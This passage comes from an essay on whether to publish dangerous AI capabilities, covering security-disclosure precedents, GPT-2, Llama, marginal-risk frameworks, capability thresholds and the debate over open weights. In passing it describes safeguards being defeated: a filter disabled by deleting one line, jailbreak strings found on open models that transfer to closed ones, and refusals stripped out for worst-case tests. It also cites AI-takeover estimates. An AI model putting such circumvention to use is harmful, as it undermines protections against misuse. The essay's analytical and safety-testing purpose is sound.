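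The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows why both sides could claim to be right. It infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft database program. Its code resembled a demonstration that the flaw's discoverer had presented at a conference, so publication probably helped the attacker. But Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier that the victims had not installed.

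Metasploit, a free tool first released in 2003, packages working exploits so that a user can choose a target and launch an attack without writing code. Critics feared it would arm unskilled attackers, and attackers did adopt it. It also became a standard tool for the security testers whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Its net effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The comparison with AI is limited because Metasploit mostly contains exploits for flaws that are already public. Defenders can block most of these exploits by installing patches, but those patches don't protect against a model that finds new flaws.

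The fourth dispute began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls on the systems used to build and deliver "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing it, chiefly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send details of a flaw to a colleague abroad. The department shelved the draft, and in 2017 Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks.

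This is the closest of the four precedents to the problem of models that can hack. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques to find flaws, so restricting those techniques also restricts defenders. Governments can avoid some of the harm to defenders by acting against particular sellers, as the United States did in 2021 when it blacklisted the Israeli spyware company NSO Group.

### Who gains from publication

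AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that these might not apply to AI. An attacker gains from a publication only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them, and if someone can find a good solution and spread it cheaply.

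Software flaws fit these conditions, since attackers may well find a flaw on their own, and its maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only full remedy was to replace the master-key system. Disclosure favors attackers even more with nuclear weapons, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

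Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would resemble the locks. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but companies would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so it could still be worthwhile in those cases.

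Their argument is less straightforward for models that hack. These models attack software, which is the easiest kind of target to repair. But publishing a flaw creates the need for one patch, while publishing a capable model lets attackers look for many flaws at once. Maintainers then have to repair each flaw they find, and owners have to install every repair.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase often helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search little, they tend to find different flaws, so attackers can still use most of the ones they discover. As both search more, defenders eventually find nearly every flaw that attackers find.

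Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers are left with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws on average. If only half of the repairs reach the machines in use, attackers are left with 100 × p × (1 − p/2).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if every repair is installed | Usable flaws if half are installed |
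|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

Better tools eventually favour defenders when owners install every patch, but attackers keep gaining when owners install only half of them. Incomplete patching can therefore remove the long-run advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to have.

It matters who gets a better tool first. If defenders find 90% of 100 flaws, attackers find 10% and owners install every repair, attackers have only one flaw left to use. If the two rates are swapped, they have 81. Supporters of early access for defenders can cite the first result, and opponents of withholding can cite the second if they think attackers already have an equivalent tool.

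### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2, a text generator built by the laboratory OpenAI, was an early test of these ideas on an AI model. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, and was trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, about half of its samples were reasonable. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both later of Anthropic, were among the post's co-authors.

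OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse on social media. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many groups could publish something similar at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still attribute to OpenAI, does not appear in the announcement. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient opposing the decision, connects the phrase with the media coverage.

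Many critics said the model was too weak to be dangerous. Others accepted that it was dangerous and said this was a reason for more openness. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, made both arguments, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. He first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous, and later justified publishing his own team's model by arguing that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* opposed full release, arguing that older tools such as Photoshop were a poor comparison because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

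In May, OpenAI published a model about a quarter of the full size and adopted the term "staged release". It also gave selected partners larger versions to study. OpenAI wrote in its explanation that many groups could already train a model of similar ability, so even then it was measuring the risk of a release against what others could do without it.

In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had published a full-sized version. Soon afterwards two master's students at Brown University published one, to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the model was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, compared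 with OpenAI's several months.

Research OpenAI reported in August gave some support to its original worry. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of GPT-2's output. Fakes were also hard to detect. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the available methods reached only the low to mid-90s.

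Detectors need such high accuracy because most text is genuine. If 100 of every 10,000 articles are fake and a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine articles, so about five in six of its warnings are false.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, and cited this small increase as a reason to release the full model.

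Critics of staged release pointed out that the model had been replicated and that the predicted harm had not appeared. Supporters answered that staging was meant to gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that this time was useful for audits, and proposed that a neutral board choose who receives early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), the engineer Chip Huyen thought staging had achieved little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

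The record doesn't show whether GPT-2 was harmless, whether delaying its release helped, or whether people misused it without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The case does show that delaying a release is of little use when others can copy the work within months, unless someone uses that time to prepare.

### Llama and the argument for caution

By 2022 some developers were trying to widen access to their models while keeping control of them, and several lost that control. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model Llama only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked about a week later. In July, Meta published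 the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the fullest case for caution at the time. They accepted that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they expected that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Christoph Winter, who later co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, was a co-author, although the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim.

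Some argued that publishing a model's weights could expose weaknesses in other models, as well as let users remove the model's own safeguards. Users could disable Stable Diffusion's filter by deleting one line of code. Researchers had also used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

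Cost offered only limited protection against misuse. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but no more than 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one critical flaw might need only a few answers.

They also used Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to explain why repairing an open model is harder than repairing ordinary software. People usually want a security patch for their own computer because it protects them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

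Recommended alternatives to publishing the weights include giving auditors and researchers special access, releasing models in stages, and paying people who report safety problems. These methods preserve some of the benefits of openness, but the developer or some other authority still decides who gets access. They would not satisfy someone who wants models that no company controls. The leak of Llama's weights shows that restricted access protects the public only while everyone who holds the weights keeps them secure.

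### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate lacked a proper comparison. They proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or existing tools such as web search. A model that repeats dangerous information available on Wikipedia, for example, adds little to the existing danger.

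Their framework has six steps. The table shows how they applied it in February 2024 to the automated search for software flaws.

| Step | What the analyst establishes | Findings for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals, small groups or states could search for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Attackers already had automated search tools and Metasploit |
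| Existing defences | How society already protects itself | Defenders ran their own searches, paid people who reported flaws and used several layers of protection |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use of an open model for this purpose |
| Ease of new defences | How defenders could respond | They could use AI too, and had better access to their own systems |
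| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer | Defenders would need to keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that open models added little marginal risk when used to find software vulnerabilities. Keeping a model closed offered less protection than people might expect, because searching for flaws is often legitimate work and a developer monitoring requests cannot easily tell an attacker from a defender. But the paper found that open models had already caused clear harm through sexual images made without the subject's consent, since people could adapt the models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop.

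Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of hacking. Kapoor's group stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it did not show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society.

People can accept that finding and still disagree about whether to allow release. Six incomplete studies are a reason to allow it if critics bear the burden of proof, and a reason to wait if the developer does. The framework helps people identify the missing evidence, but it doesn't specify who bears that burden.

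The paper also acknowledged that it offered no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, and that its framework does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its conclusion about hacking described the models of early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Repeating the comparison as models improve would reveal such a change, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

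### When small risks add up

A series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 100 serious attacks a year, and each of ten new models raises the number by 10% over its previous level. A regulator who permits any increase of up to 10% would approve all ten, and the number of attacks would reach about 259. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing work by Alaga and Chen, warns that shifting baselines could let the total risk grow undetected in this way.

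GPT-2 is a small example. The full model's credibility score was 0.19 points higher than that of the model OpenAI released in August, and 0.84 points higher than that of the model released in May. If OpenAI had gone straight from the May model to the full one, the increase would have looked more than four times as large.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for most existing dangers but finds the choice of baseline unsettled. The baseline could be a world without AI, rivals' current models, or the models a developer expects its rivals to release. The last option could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The paper also recommends expressing the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

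A defender of the marginal test can reply that withholding the tenth model would not undo the effects of the first nine. The models' benefits may also add up, and defences may improve between releases. This is a good reply for a developer making one decision, but it is less convincing for a regulator, whose rule will apply to all ten models.

Shevlane and Dafoe had already asked researchers to take the regulator's view, ignoring the chance that someone else would soon publish the same work and asking what they would want the whole field to decide. A regulator could make both comparisons, using the latest models to see what one release adds and a fixed year to see how far the total has risen. In the example above, a limit of 10% over the first year's level would have stopped the second model, because it would have raised attacks to 121.

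### Monitoring in Washington, a veto in California

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. NTIA adopted the marginal comparison and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger, and prepare to act if they appeared.

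The NTIA left release as the default but gave the government much of the work of finding out whether that was safe. Published weights cannot be recalled, so monitoring can prevent a disaster only if officials recognise the danger before a developer publishes the dangerous model, or if defenders have time to respond afterwards.

California's legislature tried to require safeguards in advance through SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Critical harms included attacks causing mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill applied a form of the marginal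 test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Meta and a16z opposed it. The bill did not ban publishing weights, but supporters of open models worried that it could make developers liable for what strangers did with modified copies. They thought this might lead companies to stop publishing weights.

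The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. A rule based on what models can do would avoid the first problem, but regulators would then need reliable tests and an agreed capability threshold.

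## 2025: capability thresholds, uplift trials and the case for preparing

Newsom had objected to a law that selected models by cost and size. By then the large developers were writing rules for themselves based on what a model can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and others followed. Under these rules, a company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises not to release a model that reaches a capability threshold unless it adds stronger safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, points out that these promises are voluntary. The United States had no binding rules for leading models.

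### When the tests are inconclusive

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that they could not place clearly above or below a threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the company's policy, a model needs stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards also apply if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company applied the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them. It had expected a model to need them soon and wanted to practise first. It could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

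This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, since an unclear result triggers the safeguards. Amodei's proposal to governments a year later would put that burden on officials.

The safeguards were narrow. Classifiers screened requests and answers in real time and blocked a small class of weapons information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It wanted to stop people from extracting long chains of instructions, and did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. To protect the weights from theft, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the limit was one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them. Anthropic designed these safeguards to resist sophisticated criminals and terrorists, and did not claim that they would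 stop a state.

OpenAI faced the same choice in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology, one level below "Critical", if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but that it would treat the model as High as a precaution. The protections included refusals, automatic flagging of suspicious requests and expert review. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. According to its *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI gave a version of its next main model the same rating for the same reason.

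Both companies still released their models, but precaution changed the terms of release. The drawbacks were modest, and Anthropic described them as some extra computing and an occasional blocked question from a legitimate user. Someone weighing only benefits and drawbacks could have made the same decision. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and presented its decision as an example for other developers to follow.

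The weak point is that each company assesses itself. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on OpenAI's system card, says that OpenAI had not stated whether it met its own security standard for High models, and that the standard was too vague for any outsider to prove that it had not. Companies also set different thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one firm can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. It adds that Meta had recently published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

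### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Classifiers and monitoring work only while a model stays on its developer's servers. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, so it had to estimate how dangerous the model could become once anyone could alter it. Most developers of open models had tested only the version they released, often by counting how many harmful requests it refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead removed the model's refusals and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

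The altered model remained less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. In biology it answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. Every model failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless OpenAI's staff gave it hints.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download, including DeepSeek's R1. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version usually scored higher, beating R1 by about three to five points on a set of outside tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology without significantly advancing what the most capable models could do. This finding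 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a marginal-risk argument with much better evidence than developers had offered before. Some of its limits make gpt-oss look riskier than it was. For example, OpenAI did not train the rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them. Other limits could hide a danger, because most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, the training data included no real zero-days, and a more patient attacker might get more out of the model.

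Scoring below o3 was also weak reassurance if o3 itself may have been unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had written two months earlier that o3 outperformed expert virologists on the best public test of practical virology. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that a version of o3 prepared to show its full ability could substantially help amateurs.

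Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that risk could accumulate, because a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring the whole field to the High level or beyond. They advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal danger. They also expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may eventually reach High, and that continuing to release models safely would then probably require new methods.

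### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Written tests of a model's knowledge cannot show whether a beginner could act on its answers in a laboratory. Researchers define uplift as how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the best alternative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of uplift in a working laboratory.

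Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly chose 77 participants who could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

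| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. But only nine people in the whole trial completed the three tasks, far fewer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

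After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. Access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. People with AI also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

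Those who want proof of harm before restricting a model can point out that the main test found none and that a very large effect now looks unlikely, while those who want proof of safety can point to the upper end of the interval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have used this result to show that a model was well below its threshold, so under their rules the safeguards would have stayed in place.

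The trial is more useful for showing why the models helped so little. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Participants with and without access both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with access lost confidence in the models, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

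Most of these obstacles could shrink. Later models may make fewer errors, people are getting more practice with them, and software that connects a model to laboratory equipment could do some of the work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. By the time they published it in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, developers had released several newer models. Results from trials of this kind will usually describe models that are no longer the best available. They also don't show how much a model would help trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

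Some features of the trial made the novices' task easier than a real attacker's. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the cloning, and let people do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain the supplies, do the harder cloning, and combine the tasks into one project, all without being caught. Governments can intervene at these steps without restricting AI.

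### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general theory of AI policy on that idea. Kapoor had led the 2024 paper on marginal risk. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. They think this will take decades because companies have to turn a new method into products and then reorganise their work around them.

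Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained from it only once they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. The two researchers see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

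On misuse, they argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee can ask for a persuasive email, and so can a salesman. A model has to help with such requests to be useful, which leaves it open to misuse. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, through email filters, safer browsers and better screening by companies that make DNA to order. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

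The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls and bans on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls. They also think it would leave everyone dependent on a few models, with little protection if one leaked. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

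They do not reach this conclusion by calculating expected value because, like Sunstein, they think nobody has a sound basis for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They point out that experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that help whichever side is right, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Support for open models is not one of these measures, because they accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend it "cautiously", with readiness to change course.

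*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls part of the comparison with earlier technologies a non sequitur, because AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, as electricity's did, without AI being the same kind of thing as electricity. The reply nevertheless suggests that the essay it answers may be right about policy, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is *not* normal. On that view, the case for the policy does not depend on the comparison.

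The analogy is least helpful on misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool without the years of reorganisation a company needs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they say their case on misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on building resilience, not on slow adoption. Slow adoption may even weaken the argument for quick release. If most companies will take years to make use of a model, a three-month delay does them little harm. Supporters of quick release could reply that companies can't begin to adapt until they have access, so the delay pushes everything back by three months, but that is still short compared with several decades of adoption.

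For hacking, the same essay points to a closer precedent in automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until it fails. These tools have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems. This is good evidence that free access to a powerful tool can favour defenders. However, a skilled person usually still has to work out whether a failure found by a fuzzer is exploitable, while a model like Mythos can go on to write the exploit.

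Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down some of the largest shopping and search sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids may now face a similar period. They say progress on resilience has been slow because the American government finds it easier to give orders to a few companies than to coordinate many agencies. This is a serious difficulty for their own proposal, because showing that good defences would work better than restriction isn't enough if governments are unlikely to build them.

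### Using the adaptation period

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, argued in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that society has a limited time to prepare for each new AI capability. She started from the falling cost of training a model to any given level of ability. At first only a few rich companies can build a model with some new skill. Later many groups can, and trying to stop them all would require increasingly intrusive control. She called the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can get ready.

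The length of that period is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and were likely to catch up. By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that restrictions could gain a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to build resilience.

Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace their most vulnerable systems. If a dangerous capability takes 22 months to spread, they finish 10 months early, but if it takes 5 months, they are exposed for 7. Persuading developers to wait another 4 months would cut that exposure to 3 months, provided the hospitals start at once. A restriction helps most when defenders are almost ready and does very little if they have not begun to prepare.

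Toner's argument therefore gives a developer little reason to withhold an ability that anyone can already download. It does count against being the first to publish the weights of a model with a dangerous new skill, because doing so ends the adaptation period for everyone on the day of release.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

Few supporters of open models have tried to estimate how many people might die because of them. Greenblatt (2025) did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a few weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

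Nearly all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

These figures don't produce his total. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would require an added chance of about 0.33%. Greenblatt says that the possible harm has a fat tail and that one publicised attack might inspire others, which could make up the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation.

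He then asks whether ordinary benefits could outweigh the deaths. Counting each death as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, he estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the model openly would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than offering it only through the developer's servers. He doubts that it would, so on these benefits alone he would judge the release harmful.

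Greenblatt changes his mind because of the danger he expects later. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humanity at about 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of all people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and modify capable models, and let the public see what AI can do. He thinks these effects reduce the later danger enough to outweigh the deaths he expects from releasing the weights.

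Greenblatt does not calculate this benefit, but by his own numbers a very small one would be enough. One hundred thousand people are about 0.0012% of the world's population, so a year of open models would offset that many deaths if it lowered the expected share of people killed from 20% to 19.9988%. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and it might go in the wrong direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If that raised the later danger by the same amount, the release would cause 100,000 deaths and also make the future worse. As in Weitzman's argument about extreme losses, the conclusion depends on the largest and least certain number.

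One commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* had looked for safety research that used DeepSeek's large open models and found very little, because researchers mostly used much smaller ones. If that is right, developers could release small models and keep the largest closed, and society would still get most of the benefit. Greenblatt replied that people did use some fairly large models and would probably use larger ones in future, but agreed that this was quite uncertain.

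Another reader doubted that many terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, since they rarely try the easier ways to do enormous damage. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support probabilities as low as his. A third reader thought 0.1% was too low. Greenblatt said that his estimate was similar to those of relevant experts, and that more formal calculations existed but were not yet public. His readers therefore could not check the most important input.

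In a comment on another copy of the post, Vasco Grilo calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted to today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4%. Grilo said he had little idea whether this increase was too high or too low.

The estimate applies only to models above the threshold, and Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 had reached it. Greenblatt himself thought it plausible, but not likely, that they had. He would change his mind if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, because open weights would then have much less benefit. He would probably oppose publishing models that could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or assist in designing new biological weapons.

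His advice is more cautious than his total suggests. He would not campaign for the release of such models, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he considers it an aggressive act for one company to publish one on its own. But he also advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against release. He wants developers to remove virology from the training data, which he guesses might halve the risk or cut it to a third, and to lobby for stricter screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved the share of some biological material in the training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology, so a developer would probably have to remove far more.

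### The case for keeping dangerous models scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes the strongest opposing case. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare the most dangerous AI capabilities with the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Governments restrict uranium, certain chemicals and many pathogens, despite their valuable peaceful uses, because a few people could use them to kill many others.

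They want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track uranium, and developers to protect model weights from theft. They also want companies to check who is asking before a model gives expert help in fields such as virology. Scientists at recognised institutions would still get that help. Publishing the weights of a model with such skills would make these checks impossible.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that attackers have the advantage in particular fields, without assuming that they always do. A new virus can spread much faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine, and the computers that run power stations and water systems may go unpatched for years because their operators can't easily switch them off. In those fields, giving everyone the same model leaves the public worse off even if defenders use it well.

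This is a good answer to Greenblatt, since vetted access could give safety researchers most of what they need from open weights without arming amateurs. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who point out that inspectors could enforce nuclear controls because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. Controlling them can slow the training of new models but does much less to restrict the use of a model whose weights are already public. The strategy works only if every developer near the leading edge, including those in China, keeps its weights private, and in 2025 several Chinese companies were publishing theirs.

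The same document also proposes a form of deterrence in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. This proposal concerns who builds the most powerful systems more than who may use them, and the document's case for restricting access does not depend on it.

### Washington backs open weights

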